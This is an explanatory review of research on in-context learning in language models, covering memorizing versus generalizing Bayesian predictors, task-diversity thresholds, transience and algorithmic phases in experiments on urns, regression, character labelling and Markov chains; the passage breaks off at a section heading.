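# Why language models use several strategies for in-context learning, and what a single explanation must cover

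## In-context learning and the two basic ways to predict from a context

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to make better predictions by using the material in its prompt, while the model stays unchanged. For example, if a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model continues with the French for the fourth. The term in this sense comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

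Researchers have since trained many small models on artificial data to find out which rule a model applies to its prompt, and they have found more than one. A model may identify which training problem the prompt resembles and answer from what it has stored about that problem. Or it may work out the answer from the prompt alone, in which case it can also handle problems that never occurred in training. The two strategies are hard to tell apart on familiar problems but give different answers on new ones. For this reason, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, tie the choice between them to both the capabilities and the risks of a model outside its training data.

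### How a language model predicts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Giving the correct token a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6.

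Almost all the models in this line of research are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention moves information between positions. At each position it compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions, gives every earlier position a weight according to how well it matches, and collects a weighted mix of what those positions hold.
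- The feed-forward part, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to whatever attention has collected there.

At each position, both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, and a final step turns the last of these vectors into probabilities.

A model's weights hold what it retains from training, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls parametric knowledge. It is less clear which weights hold it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) starts from the influential finding that feed-forward layers behave like a key-value memory, in which an input pattern is the key and the associated fact is the value. Other researchers have edited single facts by changing feed-forward weights in the middle layers. But *Understanding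 the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports an experiment in which removing most of the feed-forward neurons under study barely changed the predictions, and suggests that attention weights may store knowledge as well. The idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge while attention retrieves information from the prompt is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but a tentative one.

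### What counts as in-context learning

Brown and colleagues described training as a slow outer loop that changes the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs inside a single prompt without changing them. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with only an instruction in the prompt, then with one worked example added, then with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on the trivia questions in TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. Across tasks, larger models tended to benefit more from examples.

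Worked examples are only one kind of useful context. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider definition of in-context learning in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They say a sequence calls for in-context learning whenever the best possible prediction from the whole history is better than the best possible prediction from only the current item and its position. This includes following an instruction, continuing a series of measurements, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that won't fit into a suitcase because it is too big. Many of the experiments below contain no worked examples in the usual sense, so this report uses "in-context learning" to mean any use of the prompt by a model with fixed weights to improve its predictions. A "strategy" is a rule for turning a context into a prediction. Researchers identify a strategy either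 by matching a model's outputs to those of a known rule or by tracing the computation inside the network.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3's inner loop learned a new task from the prompt or recognized one it had met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, presenting in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. It is hard to tell which happens in a commercial model, because nobody can list all the tasks in its web-sized training text and so be certain that a test task is new. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on tasks they choose themselves.

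### A training set with a known list of tasks

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design that the experiments share. A task is one hidden rule that generates a sequence. The experimenter chooses a distribution over possible tasks, draws D tasks from it and keeps them fixed. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks one of the D tasks at random and uses it to generate a sequence of length T. The experimenter then trains a transformer, starting from random weights, to predict the next item for N update steps. D is the task diversity of the training data, which Wurgaft and colleagues varied from 4 to 4,096.

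Two tests follow training. The in-distribution test uses fresh sequences from the D training tasks, and the out-of-distribution test uses sequences from tasks newly drawn from the same underlying distribution. This shift is mild because the new tasks are of the same kind as the old ones. A model trained on urns is never tested on regression, for example. The out-of-distribution test still separates a model that has stored D particular tasks from one that has learned how to solve tasks of that kind. In most of these experiments, "memorize" means storing the tasks, since the sequences are fresh at every training step and a model cannot do well by storing sequences.

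Four settings recur in the literature.

In the urn setting, a task is an urn with balls of m colours in fixed proportions. A sequence is a series of draws, with each ball put back before the next draw. The order of the draws carries no information, so only the count of each colour matters. Cagnetta and Christensen study the same problem in terms of text, where an urn is a topic, a ball is a word, and a series of draws is a document.

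In **linear regression**, a task is a hidden vector w with m components. The prompt contains pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y is the inner product of w and x plus noise. The model has to predict y for each new x. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used 8 components and up to 16 pairs in a prompt.

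**Item-label classification.** Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. A prompt held eight images with their labels and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to give. Each character kept the same label throughout training. When the query character also appeared in the prompt, a model could either remember its label or find the matching image in the prompt and copy the label from there. Two tests measure these abilities separately. The first uses two characters that never occurred in training and assigns their labels afresh for each sequence, so the model has to use the prompt, and guessing scores 1/2. The second uses the training characters and labels but leaves the query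 character out of the prompt, so the model has to rely on what its weights store, and guessing scores about 1 in 1,600. Chan and colleagues called success on the second test in-weights learning.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, later simplified the setting by replacing the images with random vectors and using only two labels. Classification fits the general design a little awkwardly because each item-label pair counts as a task, so one prompt mixes many tasks, whereas an urn prompt has only one.

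A Markov chain moves among m states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. These probabilities form an m-by-m transition matrix, and each task is one such matrix. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of length 512 from between 4 and 2,048 chains with 10 states each. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of this setup that drew a new chain for every sequence, so there was no finite list of chains to memorize. Order matters for Markov chains, unlike for urns, so unigram statistics, which record how often each state occurs in the context, don't capture the transitions. Bigram statistics do, because they record how often each state follows each other state.

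### Prior, likelihood, posterior

For each artificial setting, researchers can derive the best possible predictor and compare a trained model with it, output by output. They derive it using Bayes' rule, which involves four terms.

Suppose a person draws balls from an urn without knowing which of several candidate urns it is. The prior is the probability the person assigns to each candidate before drawing any balls. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability that it would produce the balls drawn so far. Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the draws. To predict the next ball, the person averages the predictions based on each candidate, weighted by the candidates' posterior probabilities. This posterior average is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule has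 a lower expected loss if the prior correctly describes where the urn came from.

Everything then turns on which prior to use, and the design above offers two natural choices.

The memorizing predictor is the Bayes-optimal rule for someone who knows the D training tasks and must infer which one produced the context. Its prior gives each of the D tasks probability 1/D and everything else probability zero. Write $w_1, \dots, w_D$ for the training tasks, $s_{1:T}$ for the context and $f_w$ for the next-item probabilities under task $w$. Then

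$$M(s_{T+1} \mid s_{1:T}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid s_{1:T})\, f_{w_d}(s_{T+1} \mid s_{1:T}).$$

The generalizing predictor is the Bayes-optimal rule for someone who knows only the distribution from which tasks are drawn. Its prior spreads over every possible task, so an integral takes the place of the sum:

$$G(s_{T+1} \mid s_{1:T}) = \int p(w \mid s_{1:T})\, f_{w}(s_{T+1} \mid s_{1:T})\, dw.$$

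No training task appears anywhere in the second formula. It therefore works equally well on old tasks and on new ones.

For urns, both formulas become simple. Let $n_k$ be the number of balls of colour $k$ among the T balls so far, and let $w_d^{(k)}$ be the share of colour $k$ in urn $d$. The memorizing predictor gives colour $k$ the probability

$$M(k) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \gamma_d\, w_d^{(k)}, \qquad \gamma_d = \frac{\prod_{j} (w_d^{(j)})^{n_j}}{\sum_{e=1}^{D} \prod_{j} (w_e^{(j)})^{n_j}},$$

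where $\gamma_d$ is the posterior probability of urn $d$. If every composition of the urn is equally likely beforehand, as in these experiments, the generalizing predictor comes down to the add-one rule:

$$G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{T + m}.$$

The predicted probability of each colour is its share of the balls drawn, after adding one imaginary ball of every colour. The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues gives this formula with only T in the denominator, presumably by mistake, since the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. Cagnetta and Christensen give the correct form.

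The same pair exists in the other settings under other names. In linear regression the memorizing predictor averages the D stored vectors, and a vector counts for more the better it fits the pairs in the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_M = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \gamma_d\, w_d, \qquad \gamma_d \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(y_j - w_d^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a vector to the pairs directly and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

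$$\hat{w}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $y$ lists their targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

In classification, the memorizing predictor compares the query with the D stored items and gives the label of the closest matches. It ignores the rest of the prompt, so it is in-weights learning in the sense of Chan and colleagues. The generalizing predictor compares the query with the items in the prompt and copies the label from there.

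Markov chains allow more variety because each predictor can use unigram or bigram statistics, so Park and colleagues work with four rules. The two memorizing rules identify the chain, one from unigram statistics and the other from bigram statistics, and then look up its stored transition matrix. The generalizing unigram rule predicts each state in proportion to its frequency in the context. The generalizing bigram rule estimates the transition probabilities by applying the add-one rule to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The bigram versions are optimal because the next state depends on the current one, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain for the same setting in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

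The predictors also differ in how much context they need. Cagnetta and Christensen show that picking the right urn from a known list of D urns takes on the order of log D balls, after which the remaining error shrinks exponentially with every further ball. Estimating an unknown urn from scratch is slower, because the excess loss is about (m − 1)/(2T) once the context is long, so doubling the number of balls only halves it. The memorizing predictor therefore does better on old tasks, especially with short contexts, but it requires storing all D tasks in the weights.

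### Two urns, worked through

Suppose training used only two urns. A ball from urn A is red with probability 0.8, and a ball from urn B is red with probability 0.3; all other balls are blue. Ten draws give 8 red balls and 2 blue.

The likelihood of these draws is $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0067$ under urn A and $0.3^8 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.00003$ under urn B. The prior is one half for each, so it cancels, and the posterior probability of urn A is about 0.995. The memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.995 × 0.8 + 0.005 × 0.3, or about 0.80, which is nearly what it would predict if the urn were known to be A. The generalizing predictor gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. This is a little closer to one half than the observed 8 in 10, because ten balls are little evidence about an urn that could have had any composition.

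If the balls did come from urn A, the memorizing predictor is almost exactly right and the generalizing one is slightly off, which adds about 0.007 to its expected loss on the next ball. The difference is small, but it recurs in sequence after sequence, and training tends to remove differences of this kind.

A new urn, half red and half blue, was not used in training. Twenty balls are drawn from it, 10 of each colour. The generalizing predictor gives red a probability of 11/22 = 0.50, which is correct. The memorizing predictor can only combine the predictions for urns A and B. Each red-blue pair is (0.3 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.31 times as likely under urn B as under urn A, so ten pairs are about 15 times as likely. The posterior probability of B is therefore 0.94, and the prediction for red is 0.94 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33. This error adds about 0.06 to the expected loss on the next ball,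 about nine times what the generalizing predictor's error adds in the first case.

More evidence makes the memorizing predictor less accurate. After 20 red and 20 blue, its prediction has fallen to 0.30, and it assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong urn. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes a similar effect with coins. When a network trained on a fixed set of biased coins is given a fair one, its loss at first rises with more tosses, because each toss is evidence for one bias or another and the set doesn't include a fair coin.

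As the number of training tasks, D, grows, the two predictors agree more, on new tasks as well as old. With a hundred urns of random composition in training, for example, one would very probably be close to half and half, and the memorizing predictor would base its predictions on that urn. Raventós and colleagues show the same convergence for regression. The interesting cases are those where D is large enough that storing the list of tasks takes a lot of capacity, but small enough that the predictions still differ.

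### Three questions about what models learn

An experimenter can give a trained transformer contexts and measure which of the two predictors its outputs resemble. Wurgaft and colleagues measure this with a score called the relative distance, which is 0 for a model that predicts like the generalizing predictor and 1 for a model that predicts like the memorizing one. In the urn, regression and classification tasks, trained models move between the two as D and N change. This raises three questions, which Wurgaft and colleagues pose at the start of their paper.

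It is not obvious why a model would learn the generalizing predictor. Training rewards only low loss on the D training tasks, and by construction no predictor has lower loss on those tasks than the memorizing predictor. A model that generalizes to new urns therefore has slightly higher training loss than it could have.

A lack of room to store D tasks would explain why the model falls short of the best fit, but not why it learns this particular rule. Many other rules also fit the training data imperfectly. In the two-urn example, a model could always give red a probability of 0.55, the average of the two urns, or count only the last five balls. With more urns, it could store half of them and ignore the rest. We still need to explain why the model learns the rule that is optimal for the distribution behind the tasks, even though it was trained on only D samples from that distribution.

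At some values of D, a model learns the generalizing predictor early in training and does well on new tasks, but loses that ability with further training on the same D tasks. An explanation must also cover why the model loses a rule that was good enough to learn, and why it didn't learn the memorizing rule first if that rule was better all along.

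## Behavioural experiments: which strategy appears under which training conditions

A researcher can often identify a model's strategy from its outputs alone, by giving the model contexts for which two strategies produce different answers and recording which answer it gives. Such experiments established most of the facts that later theories of in-context learning are meant to explain.

### Copying a label or remembering it

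Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a network to learn from examples in its input trained it specially to do so. They typically reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, which made memorising them useless. GPT-3 had no such training. Chan and colleagues suspected that ordinary text has statistical properties with a similar effect. For example, words come in bursts. A name that is rare in text as a whole will probably appear again within a few lines once an article has used it.

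They tested the idea by training a 12-layer transformer on the handwritten characters of Omniglot. In a "bursty" training sequence, the query character appeared three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. The other sequences used images drawn at random from the whole collection, so the query character was usually missing from the labelled images. The model could label the query in a bursty sequence by copying the label from the prompt or by remembering it from training, but in most of the other sequences only remembering worked.

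As the share of bursty sequences rose, the model got better at labelling characters that were absent from training and worse at recalling the labels of familiar ones. Increasing the number of characters had the same effect. With 90% bursty sequences, copying improved and recall worsened as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 (by rotating and mirroring the images). This is partly because each character occurs less often when there are more of them, but even at equal numbers of exposures per character, the model with 1,600 characters learned the labels much more slowly.

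Copying also tended to improve when the characters became harder to recognize, which surprised Chan and colleagues. They had replaced a single image of each character with noisy versions, and then with drawings by 20 different people. This variation made both strategies harder, but it hurt memorization more. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one of them within each sequence, also favoured copying.

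In these experiments a model could copy or remember, but it did both well only when some characters were much more common than others. Under a Zipf distribution, the character of rank $x$ occurs with probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ makes all characters equally common and larger values concentrate the data on a few. The model only copied at $\alpha = 0$ and only remembered at high values. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, it copied labels for new characters and also remembered the labels of the ten most common characters from training. It did not remember the labels of rare characters at any value. Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may differ under other training regimes.

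The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, never copied labels better than chance, despite having the same training data and number of weights as the transformer.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Accuracy on old and new characters shows which way the data push a model, but not how close its predictions are to the best possible ones. Raventós and colleagues could measure that closeness in linear regression, where the memorizing and generalizing predictors both have known formulas. They trained an 8-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step, and varied the number of regression vectors.

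With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's error on those tasks was almost exactly that of the memorizing predictor, and on new tasks it did far worse than ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. As the number of training tasks grew, the model appeared to move gradually towards ridge regression. To check for a sharper change, Raventós and colleagues gave the model more sequences per task by doubling and then quadrupling the batch size. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra training brought the model closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect. From 2^15 (32,768) tasks onwards, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, on training tasks and new ones alike. This point of reversal is the diversity threshold, and it was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

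The 32,768 training vectors don't cover the space of possible tasks well enough for memorizing them to amount to generalizing. With that many vectors, the memorizing predictor still does much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The model matches ridge regression even on a vector halfway between two training vectors, where the memorizing predictor does badly. The number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, but moving from 8 to 16 to 32 dimensions raised the threshold only from about 2^14 to 2^15 to 2^16.

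Another possibility is that the model memorizes the vectors imprecisely and the imprecision happens to help on new tasks, which would make generalization a by-product of limited capacity. Raventós and colleagues tested this by building a predictor that replaced each stored vector with a cloud of nearby vectors, with the width of the clouds tuned to minimize error on new tasks. The transformer still had lower error on new tasks. They also drew the training vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the usual bell curve. Ridge regression is no longer optimal in that case, and above the threshold the model learned the rule that is. So it seems to learn the distribution behind the tasks, and not just a fixed formula for regression.

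Models trained on many tasks may generalize only because training stopped too early. To test this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, for 2 million steps. With few tasks, its predictions on new tasks approached ridge regression and then moved away again. The step of closest approach grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of tasks. Above 2^10 tasks, the predictions kept approaching ridge regression until the end of the run, longer than this formula predicts. Raventós and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in how the model learns, but acknowledge that every run was finite and that the learning rate was falling. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this interpretation because their own urn models drifted slowly towards memorization even with many tasks.

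### Losing the ability to generalize

The small regression model that approached ridge regression and then moved away from it showed transience, the loss of an acquired ability to generalize. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on transience. Its experiments used the same character task as Chan's earlier ones, but ran for up to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier ones had stopped after 500,000.

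In earlier experiments, some models lost the ability to copy, but a shift to memory was to be expected because the training data included sequences that copying couldn't solve. Singh and colleagues found that models also lost this ability when every training sequence was bursty, so that copying could get every training label right. Accuracy on characters with freshly assigned labels rose, peaked and then fell, while recall of stored labels slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline in copying.

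The data conditions that favour copying also make it last longer. Copying reached a higher peak and declined more slowly when the training set had more characters. Singh and colleagues found that this held even when the number of images was fixed. They compared two training sets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. Copying peaked higher and declined more slowly with the first set. A Zipf distribution with $\alpha = 1$ delayed both the peak and the decline, while at $\alpha = 2$ the model never learned to copy. Copying also declined, and did so faster, when the items were not images but clusters of token vectors taken from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta.

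Singh and colleagues conjecture that a model stops copying labels from the context, even when this gives the right answer, because attention never puts exactly zero weight on irrelevant positions. A copied label therefore always comes with a little interference, which keeps the model from giving the right answer quite full probability. A label stored in the model's weights doesn't have this problem, so using it can lower the loss further. They also suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, partly because wider models lost in-context learning more slowly. The evidence for both ideas is indirect. A penalty on large weights did stop the decline over the length of their runs, but the resulting models stored few labels or none.

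### Four rules for one Markov chain

By 2023, researchers had found a threshold in one setting and transience in another, using different models and measures. Park and colleagues looked for a single task that would show both. They chose Markov chains, where a model also has to learn that order matters, and trained a two-layer transformer on between 4 and 2,048 chains for about 108,000 steps.

The model's behaviour can be described with four rules: unigram and bigram retrieval, which memorize, and unigram and bigram inference, which generalize.

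For training chain $d$, write $P_d(i,j)$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\pi_d(i)$ for the share of its time that the chain spends in state $i$ in the long run. Both retrieval rules predict the next state by averaging the stored chains:

$$p(s_{T+1}=j) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \gamma_d\, P_d(s_T, j), \qquad \gamma_d \propto p_d\, L_d,$$

where $p_d$ is how often chain $d$ occurs in training. They differ in the likelihood $L_d$ that they use to recognize a chain:

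$$L_d^{\text{uni}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_d(s_t), \qquad L_d^{\text{bi}} = \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_d(s_{t-1}, s_t).$$

The inference rules need only counts. Let $i$ be the current state, $n_j$ the number of times $j$ occurs in the context, $n_{ij}$ the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, and $n_i$ the number of earlier occurrences of $i$. Then

$$p^{\text{uni}}(j) = \frac{n_j}{T}, \qquad p^{\text{bi}}(j) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + m}.$$

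A small example shows how much the rules' predictions can differ. Suppose training used two equally common chains, each with states a and b. The first chain switches state with probability 0.1 at every step, and the second with probability 0.6. The context is a b a b a b a b a, from a new chain that always switches, so the right prediction is b with probability 1.

| Rule | How it reaches its prediction | Probability of b |
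|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains spend half their time in each state, so the counts can't separate them; average 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Bigram retrieval | Eight switches in a row make the second chain almost certain | 0.60 |
| Unigram inference | b makes up 4 of the 9 states | 0.44 |
| Bigram inference | b has followed a 4 times out of 4; add one for each state | 0.83 |

Only the last rule comes close to the truth, and a longer context would bring it closer. Bigram retrieval would stay at 0.60 at any context length.

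### Two tests and a map of the results

To find out which rule a trained model follows, Park and colleagues first recover the transition matrix $\hat P$ implied by its predictions. They give the model ten contexts of about 400 states, one ending in each of the ten states, and record the probabilities it gives for the next state. The true matrix is written $P^*$. They compare matrices by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are the same.

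One test shuffles the context. This leaves the unigram counts alone and destroys the information about which state followed which. A model that depends on bigrams should therefore get much worse, and a model that depends on unigrams shouldn't. The score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_{\text{shuffled}} \,\|\, P^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^* \,\|\, P^*)},$$

where every row of $\Pi^*$ holds the chain's long-run frequencies. The denominator is the error of a predictor that knows these frequencies perfectly and nothing about order. A model that infers the bigrams accurately is left with just the frequencies after shuffling, so it scores about 1.

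The other test looks for traces of the training chains. Park and colleagues give the model a context from a new chain and check whether $\hat P$ lies closer to the training matrices than to an equally large set of random matrices that the model has never met:

$$1 - \frac{\min_{P \in \text{training}} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)}{\min_{P \in \text{random}} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)}.$$

If the model does not favour its training chains, the two minima are about equal and the score is near 0. If it reproduces one of the training chains exactly, the score is 1. For both tests, values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

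Together, the tests divide the plane of training steps and number of chains into four regions, one for each rule. Park and colleagues call these regions algorithmic phases, by analogy with the phases of matter. With 4 chains, the model settles on bigram retrieval. With 2,048 chains, it moves from unigram inference to bigram inference and stays there until the end of the run. With 64 chains, it starts with unigram inference and switches to bigram inference after several hundred steps, and its error drops on both old and new chains. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly begins to shift to bigram retrieval, and its error rises again on new chains while it keeps falling on old ones.

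The map combines the two earlier findings. Increasing the number of chains at a fixed training time produces a diversity threshold like the one in regression. Training for longer on a fixed, middling number of chains produces transience. Both experiments cross the same boundary from different sides, so the position of the threshold depends on when in training it is measured.

Transience can drastically change a model's predictions. Park and colleagues gave a model a context that repeated the states 0, 1, 2, a pattern that a randomly drawn chain is very unlikely to produce. During the bigram inference phase, the model continued the pattern without a mistake. After it switched to bigram retrieval, it followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

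Context length also matters. With 16 chains and about 26,000 training steps, the error on new chains first rises as the context grows, then falls. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model switching rules as the context grows. At short lengths the model retrieves a training chain, and a little more context makes it weight a wrong chain more heavily. At longer lengths it uses unigram inference instead. Retrieving the closest match hurts because, with ten states, a new chain usually lies farther from its nearest neighbour in the training set than from the average of all chains, so predicting from the average would be more accurate.

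### Predicting performance on new tasks from old ones

Models near the boundaries don't follow any single rule. For these cases Park and colleagues fit a blend, which they call linear interpolation of algorithms. Write $p_a$ for the predictions of rule $a$. The method finds the weights $c_a$ that bring the blend closest to the model's own predictions:

$$\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{\text{model}} - \textstyle\sum_a c_a\, p_a\big)^2\Big], \qquad c_a \ge 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_a c_a = 1.$$

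The fit uses only sequences from training chains. It is very close almost everywhere, with a squared error of around 0.001 that rises to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases.

When Park and colleagues keep the weights fixed and apply the same blend to new chains, it reproduces the model's error throughout training, including the sudden improvement and the slow relapse. This is stronger evidence than a good fit with adjustable weights. The blend can do this because the rules differ only slightly on old chains but a great deal on new ones, so a small shift in weight that barely changes the training loss can have a large effect on new chains. In one model with 128 chains, the arrival of bigram inference barely changed the error on old chains but greatly reduced it on new ones.

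They also tested whether the method would find phases with any set of rules. When they replaced the four rules with four arbitrary ones, such as always predicting state 0, the weights stayed nearly constant through training. When they included all eight rules, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

Park and colleagues interpret the shifting weights as a competition that bigram retrieval slowly wins because it has the lowest loss on the training chains. But the weights add up to 1 by construction, so one can't rise without another falling, and the fit would look the same if the rules coexisted in the network without interfering with each other.

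### The same two phases in three other tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether the division into phases holds beyond Markov chains, and for this they needed a score that means the same thing in every setting. Let $h$ be the trained model, $M$ the memorizing predictor, $G$ the generalizing predictor, and $d(\cdot,\cdot)$ a distance between predictions, either Euclidean distance or a symmetric version of KL divergence. The relative distance is

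$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r + 1}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}.$$

A perfect match with $G$ makes $r = -1$ and the score 0, and a perfect match with $M$ makes both 1.

After 10 red and 10 blue draws from the new urn, which holds equal numbers of each colour, the generalizing predictor gave red a probability of 0.50 and the memorizing one gave 0.33. A model that gives red 0.45 is 0.05 from the first and 0.12 from the second, so with plain differences as the distance it scores about 0.29, fairly close to generalizing. But a model that gives red 0.90 is 0.40 from the generalizing predictor and 0.57 from the memorizing one, and it scores exactly 0, the same as a perfect generalizer. A low score is therefore meaningful only if the model is also close to $G$ in absolute terms. Wurgaft and colleagues report the absolute distances too.

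They trained transformers on urns, linear regression and two-label classification, and plotted the relative distance for each combination of task diversity and training time. The three maps are similar. At a fixed training time, the models' predictions shift from resembling the memorizing predictor to resembling the generalizing one as task diversity increases. At intermediate diversity, a model first resembles the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one. Models blend the two predictors mainly near the boundary between these regions. Very early in training, neither predictor fits well because the model still uses a cruder strategy, such as always predicting the average in regression.

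This is good evidence that thresholds and transience aren't specific to one task. The models predict a distribution over colours in one setting, a number in another and a label in the third, yet the results were regular enough for Wurgaft and colleagues to fit all the maps with one Bayesian model. But they acknowledge that they chose settings in which two predictors are nearly enough. The urn task, for example, never produces the separate unigram and bigram versions seen in Markov chains.

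### Whether a universal account is possible

Park and colleagues argue that in-context learning is a mixture of different algorithms rather than a single ability, so it may be infeasible to make claims about it that hold in all settings. Their map shows that, within one simple task, the dominant rule changes with the number of chains, the training time and the length of the context. The order in which the rules appear changed when the model learned its own encoding of positions, and the boundaries on the map moved with the model's width, the number of states and how the data was split into tokens. A finding such as "the model retrieves tasks from training" can therefore stop being true of a network after a few thousand more training steps.

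Most of the theory concerns pairs of inputs and outputs, but Lampinen and colleagues consider a wider range of ways that language models use their prompts. A model translates better when the prompt presents the answer as the work of a masterful translator, and it can benefit from explanations added after the worked answers, or from a list of similar problems without solutions. The simplest case is memory, where a network trained to reproduce a vector after a delay can do so for vectors that were not in its training data. This is a minimal kind of learning from context. Lampinen and colleagues expect these abilities to share some machinery and sometimes to interfere with one another. For instance, when a model ignores examples with deliberately swapped labels, a stored association may be overriding what the prompt shows.

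They also distinguish between what a model can learn in context, how the prompt can convey it, and how flexibly the model can apply it afterwards. The experiments on urns, regression, characters and chains test only a small part of this range. They test whether a model can learn a new task of a familiar kind, but not whether it can learn the same task from a description or apply a rule learned on numbers to letters.

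Still, the two arguments lead to somewhat different conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues see the breadth of the phenomenon as a reason for a common framework, in which every such ability results from training on sequences where context helps prediction. The evidence of Park and colleagues rules out less than their conclusion suggests. It rules out a single strategy that all models use, but not a single principle that determines which strategy a model uses when. Their own explanation of transience is a candidate for such a principle. It holds that the rule with the lowest training loss eventually prevails, even if it is slow to learn. Three of the four authors later worked with Wurgaft on a general model of this kind. These experiments don't show whether any such principle would extend to instructions and role-play.

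### What matching outputs cannot settle

All these comparisons depend on a list of candidate rules chosen in advance. Park and colleagues considered two more rules, which identify a chain and then predict its long-run frequencies, but dropped them because they added little to the fit. With many chains, however, one of the two made a small contribution that overlapped with that of unigram inference, so the data don't fully determine how much weight each deserves. In regression, a comparison between only two predictors would have missed the blurred-memory predictor, a plausible rule that took a separate experiment to exclude. A close fit guarantees that any better rule must give similar predictions on the contexts tested, but its predictions could still differ on other contexts.

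A stricter comparison also looks at how predictions respond to small changes in the input, because two rules that agree at a set of test points can easily respond differently. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, used this comparison to test whether a transformer learns from examples by gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error used to train networks, within a single pass over the prompt. They trained one-layer transformers to classify points from labelled examples and compared each one with an explicit gradient-descent step. They measured the difference between the two predictions, and whether both shifted in the same direction and by the same amount when the query point moved slightly.

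But even perfect agreement in outputs and sensitivities would leave the mechanism undecided. For standard attention, the gradient-descent step that Dragutinović and colleagues derive comes down to

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(c \sum_{i} a_i\, y_i\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, $a_i$ is the attention that the query pays to that example, $c$ is a constant, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. One can read this as a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. One can equally read it as a vote, in which every example votes for its own label and the examples most like the query count most. The two descriptions give the same prediction for every possible input, so no experiment on outputs could favour one over the other.

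## A model fitted to behaviour: strategies weighed by loss and complexity

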